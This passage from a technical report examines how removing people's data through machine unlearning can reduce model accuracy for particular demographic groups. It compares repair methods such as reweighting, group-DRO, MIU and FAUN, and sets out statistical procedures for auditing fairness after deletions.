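Suppose a bank has 1,000 records, 100 of them from group B, and deletes half of group B's records. The 50 that remain each get a weight of 2, and the other 900 records each keep a weight of 1. Group B again makes up 10% of the draws, instead of the 5.3% it would have without reweighting.

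In the earlier example of a model that uses one number for everyone, this repairs all the damage, returning the number to 0.10 and the small group's error to 0.81. In the pay example it doesn't help, because when a group shrinks from ten people to five, the model has only five records to learn the group's base level of pay from, and drawing each record twice adds no information.

The table shows group accuracy after half of one group's examples were removed.

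| Group | Original | Retrained | Retrained with reweighting | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men (CelebA) | 40.6 | 34.4 | 41.3 | All |
| Waterbirds on land (Waterbirds) | 56.6 | 49.4 | 51.6 | 31% |
| Black people aged 20 to 29 (FairFace) | 71.2 | 58.7 | 69.6 | 87% |
| One group of sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 59.3 | 50.8 | 58.8 | 94% |

Reweighting also narrowed the equalized odds gap on all four datasets, and overall accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of ordinary retraining's.

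The result on Waterbirds may be weak because only 28 images of the group were left. De Min and colleagues think the model overfits these images because it trains on them so often. The gain of 2.2 points is also well within the variation between runs.

Reweighting recovered less accuracy as more of a group's examples were removed, as expected if removal loses information that reweighting can't restore. When 90% of the group's examples were removed, reweighting recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy on CelebA, half on FairFace and a tenth on Waterbirds.

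These figures probably overstate how well reweighting would work for ordinary deletion requests. The deletions had also changed how common each label was within a sex or ethnicity, and the weights undid that change.

### Training for the worst-off group

Reweighting tries to restore the original model's results, including any unfairness they already had. Group-DRO (short for distributionally robust optimization) instead looks for the model whose worst group does best:

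$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \text{error}_g(\theta).$$

During training, the method keeps increasing the penalty for mistakes on whichever groups have the highest error. In the single-number example, it would choose 0.5, which gives both groups an error of 0.25. The small group's error falls from 0.81, but the large group's rises from 0.01, and the population's average error rises from 0.09 to 0.25. The method would still choose 0.5 if half the small group left, because its formula doesn't include group sizes.

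When De Min and colleagues retrained with group-DRO after deleting half of each group, accuracy rose to 63.1% for blond men and 83.1% for waterbirds on land, both far above the original model's accuracy. Overall accuracy fell by less than a point on CelebA and rose by four points on Waterbirds. But on FairFace, the depleted group did slightly worse than with ordinary retraining (57.4%), and overall accuracy fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. De Min and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's many groups. Group-DRO also needed its own tuning, while reweighting worked with the original model's settings.

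They also prefer reweighting because group-DRO raised accuracy on the deleted photographs of blond men from 41.9% to 67.4%, which makes it a confusing reference for judging whether an approximate method has forgotten them. But the group-DRO model never trained on those photographs, and it was nearly as accurate on unseen blond men, so the increase shows that it got better at recognising blond men, not that it retained the deleted photographs. A company that can afford to retrain might reasonably choose group-DRO over returning to 41% accuracy.

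### MIU, a repair without full retraining

MIU, which De Min and colleagues designed, adjusts the original model in ten passes through the data, compared with 30 for retraining. It relies on mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If two groups are equally common and a network's features always reveal which one a person belongs to, the mutual information is one bit. If a yes-or-no signal in the features identifies the group correctly 75% of the time, it is about 0.19 bits. For features $z$ and groups $g$,

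$$I(Z;G) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(z,g)}{p(z)\,p(g)}\right].$$

These probabilities are too hard to calculate for a real network, so MIU trains a small second network, $T$, to tell real pairs of features and groups from shuffled ones. The estimate is

$$\mathcal{M} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T(z,g)] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T(z,g)}\big].$$

MIU then minimises the sum of three terms:

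$$\underbrace{L_{\text{retained}}}_{\text{retaining}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{M}_{\text{forget}}}_{\text{unlearning}} + \lambda\,\underbrace{\big(\mathcal{M}_{\text{retained}} - \mathcal{M}_{\text{retained}}^{\text{original}}\big)^2}_{\text{calibration}}.$$

The retaining term is the ordinary training error on the retained set, with reweighting. The unlearning term makes the features of the deleted images less informative about their group. Each group combines a label (hair colour) with a trait (sex), so this weakens the features' link to both. The calibration term keeps the features of the retained images about as informative about group as they were in the original model, which is meant to protect the people whose images remain. De Min and colleagues stop the unlearning steps after five passes.

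The next table compares MIU with the other approximate methods when all use reweighting. Each figure is the model's accuracy on the depleted group after half of that group's examples were removed.

| Group | Retrained | L1-sparse | SalUn | SCRUB | MIU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 41.3 | 34.8 | 41.1 | 43.0 | 41.3 |
| Waterbirds on land | 51.6 | 53.7 | 39.0 | 44.3 | 53.7 |
| Black people aged 20 to 29 | 69.6 | 67.0 | 63.7 | 70.2 | 70.3 |
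| One group of sentence pairs | 58.8 | 49.2 | 51.9 | 62.4 | 56.6 |

Only MIU stayed within 2.5 points of the reweighted retrained model on all four datasets. But on CelebA, most of the benefit came from reweighting. Without reweighting, MIU's accuracy for blond men was 36.3%, barely above SCRUB's 35.9%.

It is less clear that MIU forgets. Below are the results on FairFace after a smaller deletion, 10% of the group.

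| Model | Forget set | Unseen members of the group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2 | 71.6 | +7.6 |
| Retrained with reweighting | 72.0 | 71.1 | +0.9 |
| MIU with reweighting | 82.3 | 71.2 | +11.1 |

MIU kept the group's accuracy almost unchanged, but it was more accurate on the deleted photographs than the original model, so by this test it had forgotten nothing. The problem mostly disappeared when half the group's photographs were deleted, with a difference of only 1.3 points. Most real deletions will be small, though, so this result is of little help to companies.

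### Unlearning from a model trained to be fair

Oesterling and colleagues start earlier, by training the original model with a penalty for treating groups differently. Their loss adds this penalty, $P$, to the usual error of a logistic regression:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \gamma P(\theta),$$

$$P(\theta) = \Big(\frac{1}{n_A n_B}\sum_{i \in A}\sum_{j \in B} \mathbb{1}[y_i = y_j]\,(\theta\cdot x_i - \theta\cdot x_j)\Big)^2.$$

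The double sum compares the score of every person in group A with the score of every person in group B who has the same true label, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty. Because the sum compares only people with the same label, the penalty targets equalized odds. Without that condition, it would target demographic parity. The penalty can miss some bias because the formula adds the differences for qualified and unqualified people before squaring, so a bias towards group A among the qualified can cancel a bias against it among the unqualified.

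#### Why deleting one person affects everyone

In ordinary logistic regression, the total error is a sum of one term per person, so a Newton step can account for a deletion using only that person's term, but the fairness penalty can't be split into one term per person.

Suppose group A has two qualified people with scores of 3 and 1, and group B has two qualified people who both score 1. The groups' average scores differ by 1, so the penalty is 1, and training adjusts parameters that affect all four people to bring the groups closer. Deleting the person who scored 3 reduces both the difference and the penalty to zero. This changes how the other three people's records influence the model, which the ordinary removal step doesn't account for.

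The corrected step includes the change in the penalty's slope. With $m$ of $n$ records deleted and $D'$ for the retained set,

$$\theta^- = \theta^* + H^{-1}\Big(\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta^*) + \gamma\big[n\nabla P_D(\theta^*) - (n-m)\nabla P_{D'}(\theta^*)\big]\Big).$$

Here $H$ also includes the penalty's curvature on the retained set. The penalty is the square of a linear function, so its curvature is constant and the step handles it exactly. Any remaining error comes from the logistic part, as with the ordinary Newton step.

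Oesterling and colleagues add random noise to the loss during the original training to obtain a formal guarantee of removal. A company must therefore choose both the penalty and the noise before the first deletion request. If it increases one, it has to reduce the other to keep the same accuracy.

#### Results and limits

On COMPAS, Adult and HSLS, the method's results closely matched those of a model retrained with the same penalty, whether the deletions were random or came from one racial group. Its equalized odds gap was smaller than that of the methods trained without a penalty, most clearly on COMPAS. The gap was smaller even after minority deletions on Adult, where ordinary retraining had narrowed it without a penalty. Overall accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary retraining. After 5% of records were deleted at random, it was 0.6 points lower on COMPAS, 1.1 points lower on HSLS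 and 0.2 points higher on Adult.

But the accuracy gap between racial groups was less predictable, and it was sometimes larger with the penalty than without it. The penalty evens out error rates among people with the same true label. Even when those rates are equal, accuracy can differ between groups with different shares of qualified people.

Oesterling and colleagues report that their method is 2 to 20 times as fast as retraining. For a 5% deletion from the Adult dataset, it took 8.8 seconds instead of 36.8. Inverting the matrix of curvatures took 6.2 seconds, which they list separately. A bank whose model retrains in 37 seconds has little need for a faster method, unless it receives requests constantly or runs thousands of models. The method can't handle the large networks that are slow to retrain, because its proofs apply only to linear models. It could be used on the last layer of a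 network, but the layers below would need their own guarantee.

The method is also unstable when a small group nearly disappears. After the minority group in the Adult dataset lost almost all its records, results varied widely between runs, both for unlearning and for retraining with the penalty. The penalty compares group averages, and one of those averages now depended on very few people. If the group's last record were removed, $n_A$ would be zero and the penalty would be undefined.

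#### Fair clustering across hospitals

*Machine Unlearning for Federated Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (Reddy, S K and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to keep fair unlearning exact. K-means sorts records around a chosen number of centres, for example to find types of patient. The "socially fair" version calculates the average squared distance to the nearest centre for each of two groups, then minimises the larger average. Because these are averages, each record in a group of 100 has a weight of 1/100. If one patient's record is removed, the other 99 each have a weight of 1/99, including those at hospitals that received no removal request.

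In one method, each hospital summarises its groups separately, without using the groups' total sizes. A central server then applies the current sizes. After a deletion, the hospital rebuilds only the affected summary, and the server's result exactly matches that of retraining with the fair procedure and the same random seed.

Removing a whole hospital's data with this method was 35.8 times as fast as retraining, for a model that used only the initial centres. It was 2.4 times as fast with one round of further adjustment for the worse-off group, and 1.7 times as fast with two. For individual records, the kind of deletion a patient would ask for, the method was only about 6% faster than retraining.

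### Finding the dominant group without labels

FAUN, a method Orsingher and colleagues developed for models that answer questions about pictures, doesn't require information about anyone's group. It works with activations, the lists of numbers a network produces internally as it processes a question.

1. Record the activations at one layer for the training examples, and find the main directions in which they vary. (This is principal component analysis, or PCA.)
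2. Measure how far the deleted people's average activation lies from the overall average along each direction.
3. Discard the directions where that distance is largest, on the assumption that they mark the deleted people's group.
4. For each deleted person, calculate a "steering vector", the difference between their average activation and the retained set's, using only the directions that are left.
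5. Train on questions about retained people with a steering vector added to their activations, and with the retained people's own details as the correct answers.

In the last step, the model learns to answer a question about Maria correctly even when its activations for her resemble those for a man whose data is being removed. Activations like these gradually stop producing the man's details.

A made-up example with two directions shows why the third step matters. Suppose the first direction reflects sex, the second reflects individual features, and the average activation is zero in both directions for the full data and for the retained data. Three deleted men have activations of $(2, 3)$, $(2, -1)$ and $(2, -2)$. Their average is $(2, 0)$, which differs from zero only in the first direction, so FAUN discards that direction. The steering vector for the first man becomes $(0, 3)$ instead of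 $(2, 3)$. Training with the full vector would also change how the model responds to men in general.

When Orsingher and colleagues removed half of the right-wing men from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, steering without this correction left a demographic parity gap of 23.3 points. A simpler version of PCA, which used only the deleted people's data and discarded the directions in which it varied least, reduced the gap to 18.3. FAUN's version reduced it to 0.2, though the model recalled 34.8% of the deleted answers, compared with 31.4% with steering alone.

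FAUN depends on the forget set's average revealing the group, which is reasonable when most of the deleted people belong to the same one. Orsingher and colleagues argue that a balanced forget set causes no trouble because it has no dominant group to correct for. But an average can hide an imbalance. If equal numbers of right-wing men and left-wing women withdraw, the remaining men are mostly left-wing and the remaining women mostly right-wing. The deleted people's average doesn't lean towards either sex or political side, so FAUN may leave the relevant directions in place.

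A single request causes the opposite problem, because the average of one person's activations reflects only that person. FAUN would discard the directions that best identify them and might then fail to forget that person. A company could collect requests and process them in a batch, but that would delay the removals.

### Which repairs need group labels?

Most of them do, although they differ in when they need the labels and for whom.

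| Repair | Whose group must be known | Can a company add it after the original training? |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Retained people, plus the old group sizes | Yes |
| Group-DRO | Retained people | Yes, by retraining |
| MIU | Retained and deleted people | Yes |
| Fair unlearning | Everyone in the training data | No |
| FAUN | No one | Yes |

Even with FAUN, which runs without group labels, checking whether it worked requires knowing the group of each person in the test set.

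De Min and colleagues acknowledge that group labels are often unavailable and suggest discovering groups from the data. *FairGU* (Luo, Qing and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the missing labels, in models of social networks. One network predicts each user's group from their profile and connections. The main model then trains against an adversary that predicts the group from the model's internal features, with a further penalty if the main model's predictions vary with group. After a deletion request, FairGU shrinks the parameters that matter much more to the deleted users than to the training set as a whole. At one setting, a parameter that matters four times as much to those users is cut to a quarter of its size.

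Luo and colleagues report better accuracy and fairness than earlier graph methods, but their fairness steps all come before the deletion, and nothing in the shrinking step protects the deleted users' group. If the deleted users are mostly from one group, the parameters that matter most to them may also matter to the group's remaining members. Luo and colleagues also criticise other methods because they reconstruct traits users may have wanted to keep private, but their own estimator predicts the same kind of information.

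Estimated labels can also make a repair much weaker. In the earlier example of the bank with 1,000 records, half of group B's 100 members leave. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of group B but also wrongly assigns 5% of everyone else to the group. It counts 125 members before the deletions and 85 afterwards, so the weight is 1.47 instead of 2, and some of the extra weight goes to people outside group B. Group B's share of the draws rises from 5.3% to 6.9%, about a third of the way back to 10%.

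Some repairs from 2026 deal with rare classes or misleading cues instead of groups of people. *FaLW* (2026) finds that when the forget set has many examples of some classes and few of others, approximate methods typically forget too little of the common classes and too much of the rare ones. It adjusts the unlearning loss to compensate. *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget* (2026) studies models that rely on shortcuts, such as identifying a bird by its background. Many methods applied to these models forget only some of the pictures they are meant to forget. The paper's method, CUPID, forgets more evenly and doesn't need the retained data. Either idea might help with demographic groups, but these tests don't show that.

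### More weight on the people who stay

Reweighting gives the remaining members of a group more influence, though they didn't ask for it. If 90% of a group has their data removed, each remaining member counts ten times as much as before. Any error in their records also counts ten times as much, and any way they differ from the people who left affects the model's treatment of the whole group.

Reweighting may also reduce the privacy of the group's remaining members. Drawing their records more often resembles training on them for longer, and in Askari and Golnari's work on chest X-rays, longer training made many more patients detectable. De Min and colleagues ran their membership inference test only on the deleted examples, so their results can't show whether reweighting exposed the people who stayed. If reweighting protects a group's accuracy but reduces its remaining members' privacy, some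 of them would be worse off overall.

The main reply is that reweighting gives the group no more total weight than it had before anyone left. Without the extra weight, the people who stayed would get worse predictions because of other people's choices. A company can also cap the weights. If 90 of the bank's 100 group B members leave and the bank caps each remaining member's weight at 3, the group makes up 3.2% of the draws, compared with 1.1% without reweighting and 10% with full weights. Adding noise during training would lower the privacy risk, but it tends to reduce accuracy most for small groups.

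### A model that differs from the retrained one on purpose

The usual test of deletion is how closely the model matches one retrained without the removed data. A model that has been adjusted to keep accuracy even across groups is meant to differ from that retrained model, so it appears to fail the test even if the data was properly removed.

This conflict disappears when the fairness repair is part of the original training. The definition of unlearning refers to a particular training procedure, which can include a fairness penalty. Oesterling and colleagues and Reddy and colleagues both compare their results with a model retrained under the same fair objective, so the usual standard applies unchanged.

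Reweighting is harder to reconcile with deletion because its weights use the group sizes from before the deletion, so the people who left still affect the model through a head count. In a large group this hardly matters, since one departure from 1,000 raises the weight only to 1.001. In a group of two, one departure raises it to 2, which reveals that someone left. A company could avoid this by weighting groups to match their shares of the population it serves instead of their shares of the old training data. That target doesn't depend on who has withdrawn, and it may be fairer if a group was under-represented to begin with.

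Repairing a model using only the remaining data respects deletion requests, because the people who made them didn't ask for the model to work badly for others like them. Haruna argues that more complete forgetting makes a model less fair, and that CLIP's internal geometry makes this unavoidable. However, those experiments removed a concept, not anyone's photographs.

With approximate methods, the practical difficulty is telling a repair from a failure to forget. The split into a data-loss effect and a method effect needs a third part, the repair effect, which is the change from the ordinary retrained model to one retrained with the repair. For MIU with reweighting on FairFace, after half of the group's images were deleted, the parts are

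$$\underbrace{-12.5}_{\text{data loss}} + \underbrace{10.9}_{\text{repair}} + \underbrace{0.7}_{\text{method}} = -0.9.$$

De Min and colleagues could calculate these because they had retrained the model both ways. A company that uses MIU to avoid retraining sees only the total, a drop of 0.9 points, and a method that did nothing would have produced a similar number. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports a similarly ambiguous result. Its method produced a model that was more accurate on rare image classes than the retrained model, which could be a real improvement or a trace of the deleted data.

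Cianfarani and Cohen distinguish measures of whether the data are gone from measures of how closely a model approximates retraining. This distinction is essential for repaired models, which can pass a test of whether the data are gone while rightly failing a test of similarity to a retrained model.

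## How should a model be tested for unfairness after data are removed?

The most informative test is to run the models from before and after the removal on the same people, none of whom were in the training data, and count how many predictions in each group changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. It is also necessary to check whether the model has forgotten the deleted data, because it may look fair only if it hasn't. The main difficulty is testing small groups. If a group makes up 1% of users, a random test set would need about 43,000 people to reliably detect a three-point fall in the group's accuracy.

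Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, study this kind of comparison for models that change over time. They do not examine deletion, but most of their advice still applies because an unlearned model is also an updated model.

### The procedure

1. Record how many people each group had in the training data, how many left and how many remain. Do the same for each true label within a group, because losing mostly one label can bias a model even if the group's size hardly changes.
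2. Choose the measures, the smallest change that would matter and the way of calculating intervals before looking at any results.
3. Save the original model's predictions for a test set of people who were never in the training data. With these predictions, the company doesn't have to keep a model that still contains the deleted data's influence.
4. Run the unlearned model on the same people, and the retrained model too if the company can afford one.
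5. Report each group's accuracy, true positive rate and false positive rate under every model, with an interval for each change.
6. Test forgetting separately for each group.
7. To judge the unlearning method and not just one finished model, repeat the whole process over several training runs.

Suppose a bank does this after many members of group B have withdrawn their records.

| | Group A | Group B |
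|---|---|---|
| People in the test set | 5,000 | 500 |
| Original model correct | 4,500 (90.0%) | 450 (90.0%) |
| Unlearned model correct | 4,510 (90.2%) | 435 (87.0%) |
| Changed from right to wrong | 90 | 20 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 100 | 5 |
| Change in points, with 95% interval | +0.2 (−0.3 to +0.7) | −3.0 (−4.9 to −1.1) |

Overall accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 89.9%, so a dashboard that tracks just that figure would not show the clear loss for group B.

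If the bank also has a retrained model that is right about 440 members of group B, the data-loss effect is −2 points and the method effect is −1 point. Suppose the unlearned model is wrong about ten people the retrained model gets right, and right about five the retrained model gets wrong. The interval for the method effect then runs from −2.5 to +0.5 points. The bank can say that group B lost accuracy, but because this interval includes zero, it can't say that the unlearning method contributed to the loss.

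### How many people does the test need?

With 200 test people and 90% accuracy, the 95% interval is about four points either way:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 0.042.$$

A fall from 90% to 87% would be well within that range. To detect a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$ using a different sample of people for each model, each sample needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

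The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, so the test detects a real change of this size four times out of five. For a fall from 90% to 87%, $n$ is about 1,770.

Testing both models on the same people takes far fewer, because everyone whom both models classify correctly, or both incorrectly, cancels out of the comparison. If a share $b$ of people change from right to wrong and a share $c$ from wrong to right, the fall is $d = b - c$ and the test needs

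$$n = \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{b+c}+0.84\sqrt{b+c-d^2}\,\big)^2}{d^2}.$$

If predictions change from right to wrong for 4% of people and from wrong to right for 1%, $n$ is about 430. The reduction in sample size depends on how similar the two models are. If predictions change for 10% of people instead of 5%, detecting the same three-point fall in accuracy takes about 870 people.

The table assumes throughout that the model's predictions change from wrong to right for 1% of people. The last column shows how large a random test set would need to be to contain enough members of a group that makes up 1% of users.

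| Fall in group accuracy | Two separate samples, each | Same people for both models | Random test set for a 1% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 89% | 14,750 | 2,350 | 235,000 |
| 90% to 87% | 1,770 | 430 | 43,000 |
| 90% to 84% | 490 | 170 | 17,000 |
| 90% to 78% | 140 | 75 | 7,500 |

A company with 10,000 test people would have only about 100 from this group. Even if it tested both models on the same people, it could reliably detect only a drop of at least about nine points. When De Min and colleagues deleted half of a group and retrained the model, most of the drops they measured were smaller than that.

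The company can avoid needing 43,000 people by deliberately recruiting 430 members of the group. It must then weight the groups back to their real shares when it calculates overall accuracy. Measuring error rates takes larger samples than measuring accuracy, because only qualified people count towards the true positive rate. If half of the group is qualified, detecting a three-point fall in that rate takes about 860 members.

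Test data can also become unsuitable. Ceross and Zhu require that data from people in the test set not be used in training or in any decision about updates. If engineers keep adjusting an unlearning method until its results on the test set look good, that set is no longer a fair test of the method. People in the test set may also ask for deletion, which would shrink a small group's sample over time.

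#### Variation between training runs

These intervals describe particular finished models, so they are enough for a bank that wants to know whether the model it is about to use has become worse for group B. A claim about an unlearning method also has to account for differences between training runs.

Suppose a group's accuracy has a standard deviation of two points across runs. The 95% confidence interval for its average accuracy is about ±5 points with three runs and about ±1.4 points with ten. Testing more people doesn't reduce this variation between runs.

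*On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) points out that researchers widely use a single training seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They train one original model and run the unlearning method on it repeatedly. If $I$ is the number of original models and $J$ the number of unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average is

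$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{training}}}{I} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearning}}}{I \times J}.$$

Suppose results vary with a standard deviation of two points from training and one point from unlearning. Ten unlearning runs on one original model leave an uncertainty of 2.0 points. Splitting those ten runs evenly across five original models reduces it to 0.95 points.

### Gaps that appear by chance

Many studies report only the absolute gap between two groups. The absolute gap counts chance differences in either direction as positive, so they never cancel out, and a fair model looks unfair when the samples are small. Ceross and Zhu calculate the average measured gap for a model with a true positive rate of exactly 50% in both groups. It is 8.9 points with 25 qualified people from one group and 100 from the other, and 2.0 points with 500 and 2,000.

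Subtracting the gap before an update from the gap afterwards still gives a biased estimate. Suppose the original model has no gap and the updated model has a gap of five points. Chance inflates the first measurement more than the second, so the measured increase averages only 0.9 points with groups of 25 and 100 people, and 3.0 points with groups of 500 and 2,000. Repeating the test in ten periods and averaging the results makes the estimate steadier but doesn't reduce the bias. Measuring the signed change for each group avoids this bias.

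The choice of confidence interval also affects an audit's conclusions. Analysts often use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the test data and measures how much the result varies. In 2,000 simulated audits, Ceross and Zhu compared two of the several ways to turn these results into a 95% interval, using the same data and intervals of the same width. The "percentile" method led to 78 correct conclusions and 3 wrong ones, and the "basic" method led to 376 correct and 43 wrong. Thirteen of the wrong conclusions were that a gap had narrowed when it had not narrowed by the required amount. An auditor who tries both methods and reports the more decisive result will therefore make more mistakes.

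Ceross and Zhu recommend setting a margin, the smallest change that matters, and then comparing the whole interval with it. With a margin of one point, group B's interval (−4.9 to −1.1) shows a loss that matters, while group A's (−0.3 to +0.7) shows that any change was too small to matter. An interval that crosses the edge of the margin is inconclusive, which is different from finding no harm. This will be the most common result for small groups. If 5% of predictions change and the test includes 100 members of a group, the interval extends at least four points on either side of the estimate, so the test could not show that a change was smaller than three points.

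The mix of people in the test data also affects the result. Using US census data on employment, Ceross and Zhu compared models that were updated at fixed intervals with models left unchanged. Updating narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.7 points when they counted every record equally, but widened it by 0.5 points when they weighted each record by the number of people it represents. The false positive rate for Black people rose in both cases, which the gap alone does not show.

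### Testing forgetting at the same time

To check whether group B's accuracy held up only because little was removed, a company can compare the model's accuracy on the deleted examples with its accuracy on unseen members of the group, as with L1-sparse on FairFace. The company should do this for each group, because a method can remove one group's data more completely than another's.

Most real forget sets are too small for this comparison. With 20 deleted people and 75% accuracy, the confidence interval on that accuracy extends about 19 points either way. The company can instead test the method on several hundred members of each group who have not asked for deletion, by unlearning their data from a copy of the model, testing that copy, and then discarding it. This shows how well the method works in general, but not whether it worked for a particular request.

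*Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* proposes testing all three of its forget sets (random, canary and minority) and reporting the worst result. The measure it uses, PrivLeak, requires a retrained model.

Goel and colleagues designed a stricter test, called Interclass Confusion. The tester takes training examples from two classes, swaps their labels and trains a model on the altered data. The unlearning method then has to remove the mislabelled examples. If the model still confuses the two classes, on those examples or on new ones, the method has not fully removed the mislabelled examples' influence.

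In a rehearsal, a bank could adapt this by swapping the labels "repaid" and "defaulted" for some members of group B. The test would show whether the method removes a pattern that harms the group. But the bank would have to train a new model on the altered data, and mislabelled records are easier to notice than ordinary ones.

No single test of forgetting is enough. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) survey methods for testing forgetting in *Towards Reliable Forgetting* and note that a model can pass one criterion and fail another. They warn that a company could publish only the tests its model passed. Naming the tests in advance would prevent that.

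### Averages that hide a group's losses

Composite scores can hide a small group's losses, just as overall accuracy does. De Min and colleagues rank methods by an "average gap" score based on six measures: accuracy on the retained, deleted and test data, a membership inference test, the equalized odds gap and the depleted group's accuracy. The score is 100 minus the average distance from a reference model on these measures. Only the last two concern groups. A method that matches the reference on the other five measures but is ten points less accurate for the depleted group still scores 98.3.

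This happened to some extent on FairFace. Without reweighting, SalUn's accuracy for young Black adults was 9.3 points below the reference, yet it scored 97.1, compared with 98.7 for the best method. On Waterbirds, SalUn scored only 87.4, but about half of its penalty came from the membership inference test.

Orsingher and colleagues' overall score, where lower is better, can favour the less fair model. After data on half of the right-wing men were removed from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MIU scored 8.1 and FAUN 8.7, although MIU's demographic parity gap was 13.6 points and FAUN's was 0.2. MIU got the better overall score mainly because it recalled fewer of the deleted answers and more of the retained ones.

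A composite score gives one point of group accuracy the same value as one point on a membership inference test, and there is no reason they should be equal. A table with separate results for forgetting, accuracy and fairness lets readers apply their own priorities. If a company needs a single pass-or-fail result, it can require the model to meet a minimum on each measure.

### When full retraining is too expensive

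Without a retrained model, the company can still measure the total change for each group, because that requires only the original and unlearned models. But it can't divide that change into a data-loss effect and a method effect. Several experiments that take less computation than retraining give a rough idea of each effect.

One test is to train a much smaller model twice, with and without the data to be removed. If the small model is five percentage points less accurate for one group without that data, the large model probably depends on the data too. The size of the drop may differ, because larger models tend to memorise more and may represent the group differently. It seems that nobody has tested how well small models predict a group's drop in accuracy in large ones. A developer could check this by repeating the test with two or three model sizes and seeing whether the drop grows or shrinks.

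Another test is a control deletion, in which the company runs the same unlearning method on a copy of the model but removes the same number of people chosen at random. If group B loses as much accuracy as it did in the real deletion, the method is probably causing the harm, since random deletion hardly changes the group's data. If group B loses accuracy only when its own members leave, the cause could be either the missing data or the way the method treats those members.

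Retraining only part of a model takes less compute but is less reliable. Goel and colleagues propose retraining the last few layers from scratch, but they found that unlearning only the final layer removed a small fraction of the information about the deleted examples. A partly retrained model may therefore keep much of what it learned from the deleted data about group B, which would make the effect of losing that data look too small.

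Many companies retrain on a schedule. A bank that builds a new model every year can train a second version at the same time that also includes the deleted records of people who agree to a temporary test. Without their consent, it can compare the new model with the old unlearned one, although a year of new customers will also have changed the results.

### Repeated small deletions

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) says that companies typically audit systems at launch and rarely monitor them afterwards. It gives the example of a credit model whose overall accuracy stays steady for six months while its demographic parity gap grows past the level that would have blocked its launch.

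The effects of small deletions can add up. If each month's deletion requests lower a group's accuracy by 0.3 points, no monthly comparison is likely to detect the change, but the loss after a year is 3.6 points. Testers should therefore compare each new version with the model from the last full test, as well as with the previous month's version.

There seems to be no agreed threshold for testing again. A workable rule would be to repeat the full test when any of these happens:

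- a group has lost 5% of the records it had at the last full test, and at least five people
- the company changes its unlearning method or the method's settings
- a year has passed

The 5% figure is cautious for models that are retrained. When De Min and colleagues deleted 10% of a group and retrained, the group lost less than three points. Recently, about 0.7% of California residents a year have used the state's deletion platform. At that pace, an average group would take around seven years to reach 5%, so the yearly test would come first. But a deletion campaign within one community could reach 5% in days.

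Approximate methods need closer attention, because SalUn lowered one group's results by 24 points after removing only five bird pictures. A company using such a method should run a quick automatic check on the saved test set after every batch of deletions, and hold back the new model if any group's results fall sharply.

More frequent checks produce more false alarms. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. For monthly tests over a year, each test then has a false alarm rate of about 0.4%. Detecting a fall from 90% to 87% then requires about 760 people instead of about 430.

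An auditor can instead use sequential tests, which allow checking the evidence as it arrives without raising the overall false alarm rate. However, *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) found that when the true gap is close to the permitted limit, these audits often need many samples and may run out of budget without an answer.

### Intersecting groups

Separate tests by sex and by ethnicity can miss harm to a group such as older Asian women. Testing every combination of traits is difficult because it requires many more tests, with far fewer people in each.

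Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 subgroups. Testing each one at the 5% level would raise two false alarms on average even if the deletion harmed no one. Dividing the 5% threshold by 40 corrects for this, but detecting a three-point fall then takes about 920 people per subgroup instead of 430. That is nearly 37,000 people in total, even if all the subgroups are the same size.

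Real test sets are much smaller. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, divides its benchmark's patients into 78 subgroups. The median subgroup has 308 test patients, 54 of the subgroups have fewer than 500, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, has 30. By the same calculation as before, without correcting for multiple tests, 308 patients are enough to detect a fall in accuracy of about four points, but with 30 the fall would have to be roughly 26 points to be detected.

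Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. If a model rejects half of all applicants, it will reject all four members of a four-person group by chance one time in 16, or about 6%, so even the worst possible outcome for that group is not significant at the 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for different group sizes and overall rejection rates, so an auditor can find out in advance which groups are too small for a test to detect unfairness.

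The right correction for testing many subgroups depends on the purpose of the test. To certify that no subgroup was harmed, a company needs confidence intervals that are all correct at the same time, which takes the most data. To find subgroups that deserve a closer look, it can accept some false alarms. If it limits the expected share of false alarms to 10% and flags ten subgroups, about one will probably be a mistake. After a deletion, it makes sense to start with the subgroups that lost the largest share of their records. The company can choose these from the deletion log before seeing any results, and testing five subgroups instead of 40 needs a much smaller correction.

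When a group is too small for a statistical test, reading the individual cases is more useful than calculating another statistic. If the model's predictions for six of a group's 30 test members change from right to wrong after the data are removed, someone can read all six cases.

### What an outside auditor can establish

An outside auditor who can only send cases to a model and see its answers can measure its current accuracy for each group, given test cases with known outcomes. But the auditor needs the original model to tell whether those results are better or worse than before the deletion, and the forget set to know which groups lost data.

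An auditor without access to the original model can still compare results from before and after a deletion if it sends the same 430 cases from a group every month and saves the answers. This comparison shows the total change, but new training data or an unrelated update could also have caused it.

*Access Denied* (2025) finds that independent auditors struggle to get the data they need for even basic parity measures. It suggests that companies could release totals, with noise added to protect individuals, though these would give auditors less detail about small groups.

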